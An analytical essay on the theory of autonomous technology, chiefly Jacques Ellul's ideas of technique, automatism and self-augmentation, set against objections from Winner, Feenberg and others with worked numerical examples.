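# Autonomous technology and the technological imperative in twentieth-century critique

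## The claim that technology has escaped human choice

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops and shapes society without effective human direction. Poets and novelists had voiced it since the early nineteenth century. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, a handful of historians, sociologists and philosophers in France, West Germany and the United States developed it into several theories. All of them held that modern societies no longer choose their technologies in any sense that matters, but they differed over what had taken that choice away.

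An everyday form of the claim that technology has escaped human choice is that "the car" reorganized a town and the residents merely went along. In a town where people once walked to work and to the shops, some residents buy cars. The shops move to where there is room for parking, the bus company loses passengers and runs fewer buses, and builders put up new houses along the main road, miles from anything. After thirty years, a household without a car can hardly get to work. Drivers chose their cars and shopkeepers chose their sites, but nobody voted for the whole arrangement, and it seems to have come about on its own.

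### The authors and their books

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, published *Technics and Civilization*, a long and fairly hopeful history of machines, in 1934. He had lost most of that hope by the time he wrote the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970). Their central concept is the "megamachine", a centrally commanded organization of people and equipment that works as one machine.

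Jacques Ellul, a law professor and lay theologian in Bordeaux, published *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or the stake of the century") in 1954. French readers almost completely ignored it. Its English translator, John Wilkinson, could find only one review, in the London *Times*, according to *Confronting the Technological Society*, an anniversary essay on the book in The New Atlantis. Wilkinson had heard of the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley. In 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* held a conference on technology in Santa Barbara. Ellul did not attend, but his essay summarizing the book's argument provoked much dispute there. The English translation appeared in 1964 as *The Technological Society* and had more influence in the United States than the original had anywhere.

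Helmut Schelsky, a conservative West German sociologist, gave the argument a political form in 1961 in *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilization"). He described a "technical state" whose decisions follow from technical requirements and no longer from political will. Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, made a related argument from the left in *One-Dimensional Man*, published in 1964, the year Ellul's book appeared in English. Marcuse criticized a way of reasoning that counts only efficient control as reasonable.

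The American political theorist Langdon Winner came to the subject as a student at Berkeley, where in December 1964 a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urged the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) searched the whole tradition for "the rational core of what are sometimes less than rational positions". Much of the vocabulary later writers use comes from that book, as do some of the best objections.

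Winner observes that "autonomous" means self-governing, and that Kant used the term for a will that follows moral laws of its own making. Applying it to technology reverses the expected relation, in which people set the purposes and tools serve them. Ellul accepted this consequence and treated any gain in technology's autonomy as a loss of human autonomy: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

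### What Ellul meant by technique

In a note to the English edition of his book, Ellul defined technique as all the methods, whatever people use them for, that are "rationally arrived at" and have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. He warned readers not to expect a book about machines, as the English title leads them to do. Because the efficiency is relative to a stage of development, "absolute" means only the most efficient method that anyone has worked out so far. "Rationally arrived at" means that somebody has made the procedure explicit, compared it with others and calculated, rather than followed custom. *Technique and Control*, a recent introduction to Ellul's sociology, ties the efficiency to the goals of organizations, which makes the idea easier to apply to an office or an army.

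Machines are only one kind of technique. The New Atlantis gives the example of standardized testing in American schools, which involves hardly any machines. Once the tests are in place, teachers and officials work to raise scores and lose sight of what schooling is for. Laws, test publishers, scoring systems and statisticians come to support the tests, and no family or teacher has much say over any of it.

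In *The Technological System*, Ellul also called it a grave error to confuse technology with technique, since "technology" strictly means discourse about technique, as "biology" means discourse about living things. Winner was less troubled by the broader usage. The 1909 edition of *Webster's* unabridged dictionary defined "technology" as systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 the definition covered all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and everyday usage was broader still. Winner therefore thought the English word had become almost as broad as Ellul's French one, but he warned that a word that covers everything "threatens to mean nothing".

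The breadth of Ellul's definition of technique is a weakness in his theory, and Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, complained of it in 1962. If any efficient method counts as technique, then the statement that technique dominates every field is nearly true by definition. Ellul also needed to explain how efficient methods come to exclude the others, and he did so with further claims such as automatism, the idea that the most efficient method selects itself. He accepted that people operate machines, build roads and print newspapers. In his account, people govern particular techniques every day, and adapt to them as they do so, but they no longer control technique as a whole.

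### Self-directing change and its effects on society

People who call technology autonomous usually make two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that technical change directs itself, so that inventions follow from earlier inventions whatever the inventors want. The second is that technical change shapes society, so that work, law and family life come to fit the machines.

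Winner recounts that Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails, the basic elements of a railway. The engine remained a toy, and theatres used the cart, pushed by hand, to wheel gods onto the stage. Engineering had advanced without changing ancient society. Conversely, a government could decide to build railways after full deliberation and then find that they had changed its towns in ways that no minister had considered.

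The two claims also need different evidence. Ellul emphasized how often two or more people independently arrive at the same invention at about the same time, which is known as simultaneous discovery. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had studied such cases, including the telegraph, photography and the telephone. He thought that if Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or somebody else would have done so at about that date. This suggests that individual inventors matter less than they think. But Kroeber's explanation was that the condition of a culture determines which inventions its members make, so the choice belongs to the culture rather than the inventor. That does not support the idea that machines shape culture, and if anything it suggests that culture shapes machines.

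Technological determinism is the family of views that stress the autonomy of technical change and its power to shape society. These views vary in strength, and people who argue about determinism often have different versions in mind. The weakest version is nearly a truism. A tool that did not fix the form of some material or activity would be useless, so in a mundane sense determining things is, as Winner puts it, "what technology is all about".

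Karl Marx argued that people make their own history, but with productive forces that they inherit from earlier generations and cannot choose. Those forces limit the kinds of work, property and class that are possible. As Marx put it, the handmill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

Winner spells out two hypotheses that make up the strong version of the claim: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle as "functions of technologies", and philosophy on top. One objection is that nobody knows how to isolate one cause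 among so many. Climate, religion, markets and political structure all shape society, and they also shape its tools, which is why Japanese and Italian technologies for the same job look different. Other critics object that people remain free to choose, and compare a new device to an open door that nobody has to enter.

Winner thought these objections were valid against the strong version but much too convenient as a reason to drop the subject, given the obvious effects of railways and electrification. A doctrine can also have effects without being true. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen have remarked that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with their remark.

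### Three senses of "technological imperative"

The phrase "technological imperative" causes more confusion than any other in this literature, because writers use it for three separate ideas.

The most familiar version of the claim is the slogan that what can be made must be made. Hasan Ozbekhan expressed it as "'Can' implies 'ought'", the subtitle of his essay *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), which later writers usually date to 1968. The subtitle reverses a principle that philosophers usually credit to Kant, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan was concerned with planning, and his remedy was for planners to establish norms first and then assess what is feasible in light of them.

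The slogan is older than Ozbekhan's essay. *If it can be done, it must be done*, published by McLuhan's New Sciences, traces it to the Canadian philosopher George Grant and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan in the 1960s, but doesn't settle which of them used it first. Grant's example, in a speech at a Toronto teach-in in October 1965, was the space programme, one of whose leaders had proposed giving human beings half-electronic organs because nobody could alter the environment of space. Grant added that what must be done surely will be done. This is a prediction, whereas Ozbekhan's "ought" expresses an obligation, so the slogan has more than one meaning. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer came closer to naming a cause when he recalled, at a security hearing in 1954, that the 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He was referring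 to the bomb's development and expressly left its use aside.

Winner used the phrase "technological imperative" quite differently, to mean that a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. A society that runs its basic activities on electricity, for example, has to build the power stations to supply them. This requirement holds for as long as people want the technology to work, and it doesn't depend on any temptation or slogan.

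Organization theorists had a third idea, that a firm's technology dictates its structure. Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, surveyed about a hundred manufacturing firms in south Essex in the 1950s and published the first results in *Management and Technology* (1958). She found that firms with similar production methods tended to have similar structures. Plants that ran a continuous process, as oil refineries do, had longer chains of command than workshops that made single items to order.

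Different facts would count against each of these claims. A feasible device that everybody declined to build would refute the slogan, if taken literally. It would not count against Winner's version, in which the requirements begin only after people have adopted something, or Woodward's, which depends on comparisons between firms.

### How a choice goes missing

Marx rejected the claim that machines rule. Winner notes that he described machinery as an alien power that dominates the worker, but insisted that the capitalist who owned it had lost no control. Seymour Melman made a similar objection about weapons in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), writing that men may be captives, "but only of other men". The dispute bears on moral responsibility, since Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Ellul and Marcuse, unlike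 Marx, held that the owners no longer control technology, and Winner compares the elite to passengers who merely have comfortable seats.

So anyone who claims that a choice is missing has to show that the people in charge lack it too, not just ordinary people. This can happen in three ways, all of which could occur in the town with the cars.

Technology may escape human choice because nobody sees an alternative. For example, a town's engineers find a road full and widen it, and nobody considers bringing the shops back to the centre. Winner thought that people had accepted much technological change as inevitable because no one bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities.

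Sometimes a firm or state could decline a technique, but would lose out to rivals that use it. A shopkeeper may see that the town would be better with its shops in the centre, stay there, and lose customers to a shop with a car park. The physicist Werner Heisenberg described the same pressure among nations. He wrote in *Physics and Philosophy* that science and engineering gave so great an advantage to the countries that practised them that countries with no inclination towards them had to take them up as well. The present-day argument that competition will force firms and states to hand decisions to AI assumes that those who decline will suffer a similar loss.

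An alternative may also have existed once but become too costly to return to. Suppose every resident now wants the old town back and no neighbouring town competes with it. The houses are still miles from the shops, and the bus company has sold its buses. The people who made the original choice may not have known they were making it.

Each mechanism that Mumford, Ellul, Schelsky, Marcuse and Winner described removes choice in at least one of these ways, and the remedy depends on which ways apply. Where nobody had seen the alternative, pointing it out may be enough. It would not be enough for the shopkeeper, who needs competitors to accept the same terms or a council with the power to impose them. Once the town has spread out, somebody must also pay to rebuild it, even if people see the alternative and agree on it.

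## How efficiency replaces choice between methods

Ellul thought that people comparing two methods often have no choice to make, even when no rival is threatening them, because somebody has measured the results and one method has come out ahead. He called this automatism. It leaves them less free than a shopkeeper who is afraid of losing customers, since the shopkeeper still knows what he would rather do.

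### The one best way

Ellul took the phrase "the one best way" from scientific management, the movement in which engineers such as Frederick Taylor and Frank Gilbreth timed workers to find the quickest way of doing each job. Suppose a building firm compares two ways of laying bricks and finds that a worker lays more bricks in an hour with one of them. According to Ellul, preferring the faster way is no more a choice than judging that 4 is greater than 3. The result is the same whoever does the counting, and nobody can change it or escape it.

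The person in charge therefore only records results and accepts the largest. "Any machine could perform the same operation," Ellul wrote in *The Technological System*, his 1977 restatement. For example, he thought that when a once-impossible surgical procedure becomes possible, nobody debates whether to have it, because it exists.

In the restatement, Ellul conceded more than the 3-and-4 comparison suggests, accepting that engineers always start with several possibilities and that nothing is settled in advance. When governments began to build nuclear power stations, the United States chose reactors that run on enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium, partly because they wanted plutonium for bombs. Ellul wrote that after years of expensive trials, France and Britain had to admit that enriched uranium was the only usable formula. In his account, the winner emerged gradually,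 "with no one having to make a real choice".

The reactor story is a poor example because natural uranium was a usable reactor fuel. When Ellul wrote, Canada was already running power stations on natural uranium and heavy water, and reactors of that type still supply much of Ontario's electricity.

Ellul also used the word "automatism" for the rule that whatever can be done will be done, which sometimes conflicts with the rule that the most efficient method wins. In a footnote, he described a machine that measures twelve components of a blood sample at once. A doctor who needs one measurement orders all twelve because it is so easy, and Ellul said the examinations are useless in 99% of cases. Ordering only the useful test would be more efficient, so the example supports the first rule and counts against the second.

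### Efficiency as one motive among several

Ellul thought that people in earlier societies treated their methods differently. In his account, makers wanted a tool to work, but they also cared about how it looked and whether it was customary. Tools with the same purpose therefore came in many forms. A skilled worker made up for a poor tool instead of looking for a better one. Methods spread slowly between regions, and they took up only part of anyone's life, so people could often do without them.

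The difference in freedom between older and modern societies is smaller than it seems. A ploughwright who built what his father had built was not choosing between designs either, and Ellul himself had set technique against custom. In Ellul's account, people in older societies acted from a mixture of motives, so showing that one tool worked better did not settle which one to use.

Modern decisions still have mixed motives, as the French and British wish for plutonium shows. Ellul complained that France had often let politics and "national" motives into its technical decisions, and he regarded such motives as a source of error. He thought that the person who follows technical reasons alone will generally make the best choice, and that the others will adopt it after wasting some money.

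### The argument in four steps

Ellul's argument about competing methods can be written as four premises:

1. People can measure what each method achieves.
2. The measurements put the methods in a single order, with one at the top.
3. People adopt the method at the top.
4. Someone who adopts a method because it is at the top has not made a choice.

If all four are true, then nobody chooses between methods once the measurements are in.

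A reactor's efficiency is harder to measure than bricks per hour, because engineers have to build the reactor before they know how well it runs, and by then a government has spent the money. Designs that nobody pays to try produce no results. So a ranking by efficiency can include only the methods that somebody chose to test before there were any measurements.

The last premise, that following a ranking is not choosing, confuses judging which option is larger with deciding which to take. Nobody can make 3 greater than 4, but anyone can take 3 coins when offered 4. Ellul would answer that a sane person takes the 4, and that a decision anyone could predict is not much of a decision. This is partly fair. A fruit-packing machine that drops small apples through a mesh isn't choosing apples, and neither is a worker who sorts them with a ruler. But somebody decided to sort by size rather than taste,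 and how wide the mesh should be. Ellul's remark about the machine is true of people who apply a rule, but it doesn't address the people who set it.

Everything then depends on whether the rule is itself open to choice, which it would not be if efficiency gave only one possible ranking.

### Two plants

Suppose a company can build either of two plants. Plant A would make 100 units an hour with 6 worker injuries a year, and Plant B would make 90 units an hour with 1. Even if these figures are exact and nobody disputes them, they don't settle which plant is more efficient.

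If plant A makes 100 units an hour with 6 injuries a year, and plant B makes 90 units an hour with 1 injury a year, which is more efficient depends on how much output an injury is worth. If the company would give up *w* units an hour to avoid one injury a year, plant A scores 100 − 6*w* and plant B scores 90 − *w*. Plant B makes 10 fewer units an hour but has 5 fewer injuries a year, so it scores higher when *w* is greater than 2.

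| Value of *w* | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 89 |
| 2 | 88 | 88 |
| 3 | 82 | 87 |

Further measurement of the plants will not determine *w*, because counting units and injuries, however carefully, does not establish how many units are worth one injury.

Sometimes the weight makes no difference. Suppose a plant C makes 80 units an hour with 3 injuries a year. It is worse than B in both respects, so nobody who wants more output and fewer injuries would build it, whatever value they gave to *w*. Ellul is right about this case, and a machine could rule out C from the measurements alone. Choosing between A and B also requires a value for *w*.

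The plants can be compared in money, but the result depends on the compensation the law requires for injuries. Suppose each unit brings in a dollar of profit and the plants run for 2,000 hours a year. Plant A then earns $20,000 a year more than B and injures five more people. If the law requires the owner to pay $1,000 for each injury, A is better by $15,000. If the law requires $10,000, B is better by $30,000. In either case the owner only does arithmetic and may well feel that there was no decision to make, although legislators made one when they set the compensation. This is probably why automatism seems so plausible to people who work in large organizations, since most of them work to figures that somebody else has set.

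Even in physics, efficiency depends on what people want. Every engine puts out as much energy as it takes in, so engineers can call one more efficient than another only by counting some of the output as useful. A power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity is 40% efficient. If the town starts to heat its houses with the station's hot water, the figure may double, though little inside the station has changed.

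*Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021), a post on an economics blog, approvingly quotes a passage that goes further and calls technical efficiency "a meaningless combination of words". The passage argues that if technicians in each field decided how much of society's resources their field should get, military experts would spend everything on the army and navy, and doctors could spend all of it, and more, on health. Different kinds of goods have to be measured in units of value before anyone can add them up. "Meaningless" is too strong, since plant C is less efficient than plant B, but the passage is right about any case in which methods are good at different things.

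Ellul gives the example of French authorities cutting down large numbers of trees along the highways so that cars could go faster. He noted that trees were increasingly indispensable for health, but wrote that no deliberation took place and that "speed wins". The officials may well have behaved this way, but speed is not greater than health in the way that 4 is greater than 3. Somebody gave speed more weight, perhaps without noticing, and the lack of deliberation is a reason to discuss that choice.

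Ellul came close to the objection himself when he wrote about computers. He observed that to store the social sciences in a data bank, someone has to give words such as "class" or "ideology" a single standard meaning. Each school of thought defines these words differently, so choosing the vocabulary means choosing a doctrine. Afterwards researchers have to accept the vocabulary or do without the data, and the process looks automatic. Likewise, once a company has written *w* into its accounts, managers can compare plants for years without thinking about it.

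### Changing the measure

Ellul answered the objection that people can prefer a less productive method by arguing that such choices still serve efficiency. Industrialists had concentrated production in enormous plants and later began to break them up, and some firms gave up record output per worker for a lower but more constant output. In Ellul's view, the managers had analysed the results more thoroughly and found the old method less efficient in other respects, so they were still "perfecting the method in its own direction".

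The reply would be that a company that builds plant B has only noticed more of the costs, because injuries stop the machines and experienced workers leave. This could be true, and it could be checked. A company that cares only about output should go back to plant A once it can replace injured workers quickly and cheaply. If it stays with B, it cares about injuries for their own sake.

American steamboats provide a real test of this kind. In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how their boilers kept exploding in the early nineteenth century. The city of Philadelphia consulted experts in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress a detailed report on how to build safer boilers. Congress passed effective laws only in 1852, after about 5,000 people had died. Owners had objected to the cost of safer designs, and they had little commercial reason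 to change because passenger numbers kept growing. When the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply.

The owners understood what was good for business. They knew about the safer boilers and did not want to pay for them. People who gave more weight to passengers' lives overruled them. Ellul could still say that a boiler that does not explode is a better boiler, and that Congress had merely perfected the method. But then "efficient" means meeting whatever standard people adopt, and no decision could count against the claim that the most efficient method wins.

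Feenberg also explains why Ellul's reply is tempting. Once engineers have a safety code, they treat the thickness of the wall as part of what a boiler is, and nobody lists it as a cost of safety. People looking back see a bad boiler followed by a good one and forget the thirty-six years of argument. Feenberg concludes that the change was not a trade-off at all. That seems wrong to me on his own evidence, because the thicker walls did cost the owners money, which the law stopped them from saving.

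His other main example, which he takes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, is the bicycle. Early racing bicycles had a high front wheel, which made them fast but unstable. Bicycles with two equal wheels were safer and less exciting. Both kinds were on sale for years and suited different riders. The high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early attempt at the modern bicycle because the safer design won and later engineers improved it.

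A defender of Ellul could point out that engineers often remove a trade-off. They might redesign plant B until it makes 105 units an hour with one injury a year, leaving no reason to build A. Feenberg agrees that good design can meet several demands at once. But engineers have to decide which plant to improve. If the company had put the same effort into making A safer, A might have beaten B on both output and safety.

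French television shows how easily the measure of efficiency can shift once the outcome is known. France adopted an 819-line picture in 1947, but had to change to the common standard of 625 lines when colour came in. Ellul called this "another fine example of automatism". But an 819-line picture is more detailed, so he could equally have called it automatism if France had persuaded its neighbours to adopt that standard.

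An early reviewer, a sociology professor quoted in The New Atlantis, complained that Ellul's thesis could not be falsified because it was largely true by definition. Ellul denied this in his foreword to the American edition, writing that his forecast "may be proved false by events". He did make some refutable claims, but he was not consistent about them. In *The Technological System*, he asserted "without exception" that people never forgo a technical device. A few lines later he wrote that they very rarely do, and gave the American supersonic airliner as a case in which they had. Earlier in the same chapter, his example of trial and error eliminating a poor option was a swing-wing supersonic aircraft that the Americans abandoned. Boeing first designed its supersonic airliner with swing wings, so Ellul may have counted the same aircraft once as a refusal and once as a technical failure.

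Some of Ellul's readers have thought he exaggerated on purpose. In an interview cited by The New Atlantis, his translator, John Wilkinson, said that Ellul reduced everything to absurdity for the sake of clarity. On this reading, counterexamples don't refute Ellul, because he was warning people about where they were heading. That may be a good way to read the book, but warning that choice could disappear is much weaker than arguing that it already has.

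Winner raised a related doubt about self-augmentation, Ellul's claim that technique grows without anyone directing it. He asked whether Ellul had assumed the human insignificance he claimed to discover. The same question applies to Ellul's description of the person who compares two methods as an apparatus for registering results. That description leaves out any choice about what to measure, so it's not surprising that Ellul found no choice.

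Winner also defended Ellul against his critics by pointing out that he was writing about technique as a whole, not about particular choices. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about technical growth, but a weaker defence of automatism, because the comparison with 3 and 4 is about one person deciding between two methods. If that person does have a choice, Ellul needs another reason to think that all such choices together make no difference.

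### Patents that owners buy and shelve

One objection to the premise that people adopt the best method is that owners may prevent its use. Ellul discussed this objection in *The Technological Society*, drawing on Communist critics of capitalism and on the American economist Thorstein Veblen. They argued that business holds technique back because inventors improve machines faster than firms can recover the cost of the old ones, so firms buy the patents on new machines and never build them.

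A firm can have good reasons to keep a more efficient machine out of use. Suppose a manufacturer owns a machine that costs $10 a unit to run, and he needs another $5 a unit to recover what he paid for it. He sells at $15. An inventor then designs a machine that costs $7 a unit to run and $5 a unit to buy. A newcomer with this machine could sell at $12. The manufacturer would have to match that price, leaving him only $2 a unit towards the $5 he needs. But he would not gain by switching, because he has already paid for the old machine, and running it for $10 a unit is cheaper than buying and running the new one for $12. His best course may be to buy the patent and leave it unused.

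If the most efficient method were selected automatically, the owner of an old machine could not use a patent to suppress a new one. Nobody in the example disagrees about the measurements. The new machine is better for a newcomer and worse for the man who owns the old one, and the outcome depends on which of them controls the patent. If the owner's decision also counts as choosing the most efficient method, measured by his own profit, then suppressing a machine and using it both count as automatism.

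Ellul was more interested in why the critics were so indignant. They took it for granted that a better machine ought to replace a worse one at once, and that anyone who stood in the way was doing wrong. The Communists claimed that their own system would finally let automatism operate freely. Ellul thought that capitalists and Communists agreed that the better machine should be adopted, and that this agreement mattered more than their quarrel about ownership.

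Events in the Soviet Union fit this reading quite well. By 1977, Ellul could report that people had noticed the Soviet regime also blocked technical progress, and that Soviet economists had pointed to its difficulty in introducing automation on a large scale. He thought this had done more to discredit the regime than any ideological argument. He also mentioned Vladimir Dudintsev's novel *Not by Bread Alone*, in which officials obstruct a better machine for making pipes and readers are meant to side with the machine.

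Owners and officials under both systems kept better machines out of use, which counts against automatism as a description of what happens. The anger this caused is evidence only that many people believed efficient methods should win. People can hold that belief and still act against it, but it puts anyone who wants to refuse a method on the defensive, and it can hide the interests behind a measure, which was Marcuse's subject.

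Ellul sometimes moved from one claim to the other without saying so. He admitted that his account of how society adapts to new techniques described the wishes of the average Westerner more than actual events. He then said that we must speak of automatism even when the adaptation does not come by itself, because nobody is allowed to question the value of technical progress. But a process that sometimes fails to happen is not automatic. He was describing social pressure, which may be strong or weak.

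The pressure comes from competition as well as opinion. The manufacturer can leave the patent unused as long as nobody else can build the machine. If a firm in a country where the patent does not apply starts selling at $12, he has to respond, whatever he or anyone else thinks about progress. Ellul's separate argument about people who face technical rivals does not depend on there being one best way.

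## How one technique calls forth the next

Ellul used automatism to describe how people compare existing methods, and self-augmentation to explain why there are always new ones. Techniques combine with one another, and they create problems that only further techniques can solve. By 1977, when Ellul defended the idea in *The Technological System*, critics had called it a "mythical exaggeration". He wrote cautiously there that everything happens "as if" the system grew by a force of its own. People still do all the work, but the result adds to technique whatever their individual aims.

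### Where new techniques come from

In Ellul's account, most technical growth comes from thousands of small improvements by anonymous people. A technician without special gifts can usually improve something in the part of a trade they know, and researchers try one variant after another until something works. Even famous inventions combine older ones. Ellul wrote that there was "no invention of television", because the parts were already on the market.

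If ordinary specialists everywhere work on the same problems with the same equipment, they should get the same results at about the same time. Ellul's example in *The Technological Society* was atomic research, which he thought had reached much the same point in several countries by 1939. He later concluded that technical espionage achieved little, since any advanced country could discover for itself what another had found. Events after 1939 don't support this very well. Only the United States had a bomb by 1945, after its government decided to spend about $2 billion on it, and the Soviet Union copied its first bomb from an American design supplied by spies. Ellul did allow that using a discovery depends on resources. But governments decide where resources on that scale go, so they still have a good deal of choice even when several countries are doing the same research.

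Methods also move between fields. Physicists discovered superconductivity by cooling metals to very low temperatures, and engineers used it to build powerful magnets. Other physicists use such magnets to study plasma, which forms at thousands of degrees, though the people who worked on refrigeration were not trying to advance plasma research.

Techniques also grow because they cause problems that people use further techniques to solve. In Ellul's best-known example, households install machines that grind kitchen waste and wash it down the sink. The waste pollutes the rivers, where bacteria use up the oxygen as they break it down, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back. The later book adds that packaging fills the dustbins, so towns build incinerators, and that automation puts people out of work, so governments look for something else for them to do. Ellul quotes the demographer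 Nathan Keyfitz on a shortage of jobs in car factories: "we can take care of that by going to the moon."

But engineers have to oxygenate the river only if households keep their grinders. New York City banned them for about two decades, until 1997, wherever sewage and rainwater ran through the same pipes. Pesticides support Ellul's argument better. Once the insects have adapted, a farmer who simply stops spraying may be worse off than before anyone sprayed. When the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, many farmers switched to other insecticides, roughly as Ellul would have expected.

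Organizations also outlast the job they were set up to do. A country that needs roads trains road engineers, buys machines and creates a department to run them. When it has enough roads, the engineers and machines are still there, and Ellul observed that they go on building. He found something similar in a plan made for the American space programme after the 1970 budget cuts, in which everything was reconsidered except whether to continue. This mechanism is plausible and familiar, since people defend their jobs. The usual remedy is for whoever funds the department to cut its budget, and NASA did cancel its last three moon landings.

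### Two laws of technical progress

Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period rather than adding the same amount.

The phrase "within a given civilization" allows for cases such as the fall of Rome, after which builders in western Europe stopped making Roman concrete. Ellul also accepted that a particular technique can stop for a time, so technologies that individual countries have abandoned don't refute him. Only a society whose methods as a whole became fewer or less effective, without any collapse, would refute him. He may well be right that there has been no such society. But his law still allows progress to slow down or stop, and it allows people to steer it.

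He argues that growth is geometric because more techniques make more combinations. In the 1977 version of the argument, four factors can produce 24 combinations and five can produce 120. These numbers are wrong because they count the ways of putting four things (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) or five things in order. Order may matter in a chemical process, but an engine joined to a gearbox is the same combination as a gearbox joined to an engine. Four techniques form only 6 pairs, or 11 combinations if groups of three and the full set of four count as well.

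| Techniques | Pairs | All subsets | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

A set of *n* techniques contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows quadratically, roughly quadrupling when the number of techniques doubles. The number of subsets, including single techniques and the empty set, is 2 to the power *n*. It grows geometrically, doubling with every technique added. The number of orderings grows even faster.

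None of these figures measures how many combinations are useful. Suppose a society has 10 techniques, and each year one pair in 45 yields a new one. It gains one technique a year, or 10%. By the time it has 20 techniques, there are 190 pairs. If one in 45 still works, it gains about four a year, or 21%, which is faster than geometric growth. If only one in 190 works, it still gains one a year, and growth is arithmetic. Growth stays geometric, at 10% a year, only if one pair in 95 works. The number of pairs is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict which kind of growth will occur.

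Somebody also has to find the combinations that work. A laboratory that tested 1,000 combinations a year would need more than a thousand years to test every combination of 20 techniques.

Ellul himself withdrew part of the law. In 1977 he wrote that geometric growth was only a "potentiality", and that technique would grow this way if it developed in a vacuum. In practice, money and trained people ran short. Programming made up 10% of the cost of a computer system in 1950 and roughly 80% by 1973. Ellul saw a tendency towards diminishing returns, and quoted the journalist François de Closets, who thought progress follows S-shaped curves, speeding up at first and then levelling off. Yet Ellul expected growth to continue in other fields, with techniques of organization and psychological influence still growing even though physics and chemistry might slow down.

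Economists have since measured how much effort an advance takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that across many industries, products and firms, research effort was rising steeply while research productivity fell. Their main example is Moore's law, the expected doubling of the number of components on a computer chip every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) extended the result beyond the United States, according to Nintil, a blog on science and economics.

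Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the research, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Doubling from a million components adds a million, while doubling from a billion adds a billion. If output means components added, researchers have become far more productive. This is a reasonable doubt about the word "harder", but it doesn't support Ellul's law, which is about multiplication.

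Chips improved geometrically for decades, as the law describes, because firms kept hiring researchers. Ellul would reply that drawing more and more people into research is what he meant by self-augmentation, and that the law operates through research budgets. His figures for the United States make this hard to accept. Research and development took 2.4% of the federal budget in 1948 and 12.6% in 1965, and then funding stagnated and fell. He wrote that when growth stops in one field it resumes in another, but that doesn't explain a fall in total funding. This kind of growth continues only while someone keeps agreeing to pay more for it, unless research becomes cheaper, as companies that use AI to develop AI hope it will.

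### Autonomy from morals, politics and economics

The claim that technique is autonomous goes further than the claim that it grows. Ellul meant that morals, politics and economic conditions can slow technique down, fund it or push it off course, but do not set its direction. Some readers took him to mean that nothing could affect it. He answered by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which is constrained by other states but not ruled by them.

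*The Technological Society* illustrates technique's effect on morals with the police, who become more efficient as they escape legal restrictions and come to judge their methods by results. In 1977 Ellul added that technique had created its own morality, which values precision, hard work and a realistic attitude. To show that technicians ignore ethics, he cited a 1961 ministry survey in which students preparing for or attending France's elite scientific schools were almost unanimous that philosophy was worthless. But a low opinion of philosophy is weak evidence of what a person will refuse to do. Ellul himself mentions better evidence on the other side, the 1974 call by scientists around the biochemist Paul Berg for a halt to some genetic experiments and the Asilomar conference that followed in 1975. The halt was temporary, but the scientists asked for it themselves, and for reasons other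 than efficiency.

Ellul's case for technique's autonomy from politics includes the copper deposit at Cuajone, Peru, where the ore was very hard to extract. In 1968 Peru asked the Soviet Union to help mine it. The Soviet experts reported that only the United States had the technology and advised Peru to give the Americans the work. The advice was awkward for a government that had just expropriated the International Petroleum Company. Ellul concluded that technical superiority counts for more than ideology. The example does show how few options Peru had once it wanted the copper. But Ellul also noted that a country in this position can leave its riches in the ground, and whether to do so was a political question.

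He described the economy as a condition of technical progress or an obstacle to it, never as its cause. He wrote that a political authority or an economic system that challenges the technological imperative is "doomed". He set no time limit, so a refusal that has lasted fifty years could still count as a delay rather than as evidence against his claim.

### Is technique an agent?

Ellul denied that technology has plans, although he often wrote that it "judges", "demands" or "responds". "The system has no intention and no objective," he wrote. He also warned against treating technologies as human and called it infantile to speak of a machine that lives and thinks.

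Ellul explained that technique resembles a market. Nobody sets out to create a market, but buyers and sellers pursuing their own ends produce a price that all of them have to accept. This is a good answer to the charge, because an economist who says that the market raised the price of wheat can also say who did what: the harvest was poor, the millers outbid one another and the farmers held out for more. Much of what Ellul says about technique can be spelled out in the same way. "Technology responds to pollution" means that a town complained about its river and paid an engineer to do something about it.

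The comparison proves less than he needed, though. Governments open and close markets and tax what people sell in them. Nobody chose the price of cigarettes in a competitive market, but a tax will still raise it. So a process can move in a direction nobody intended and still change when people act on it together.

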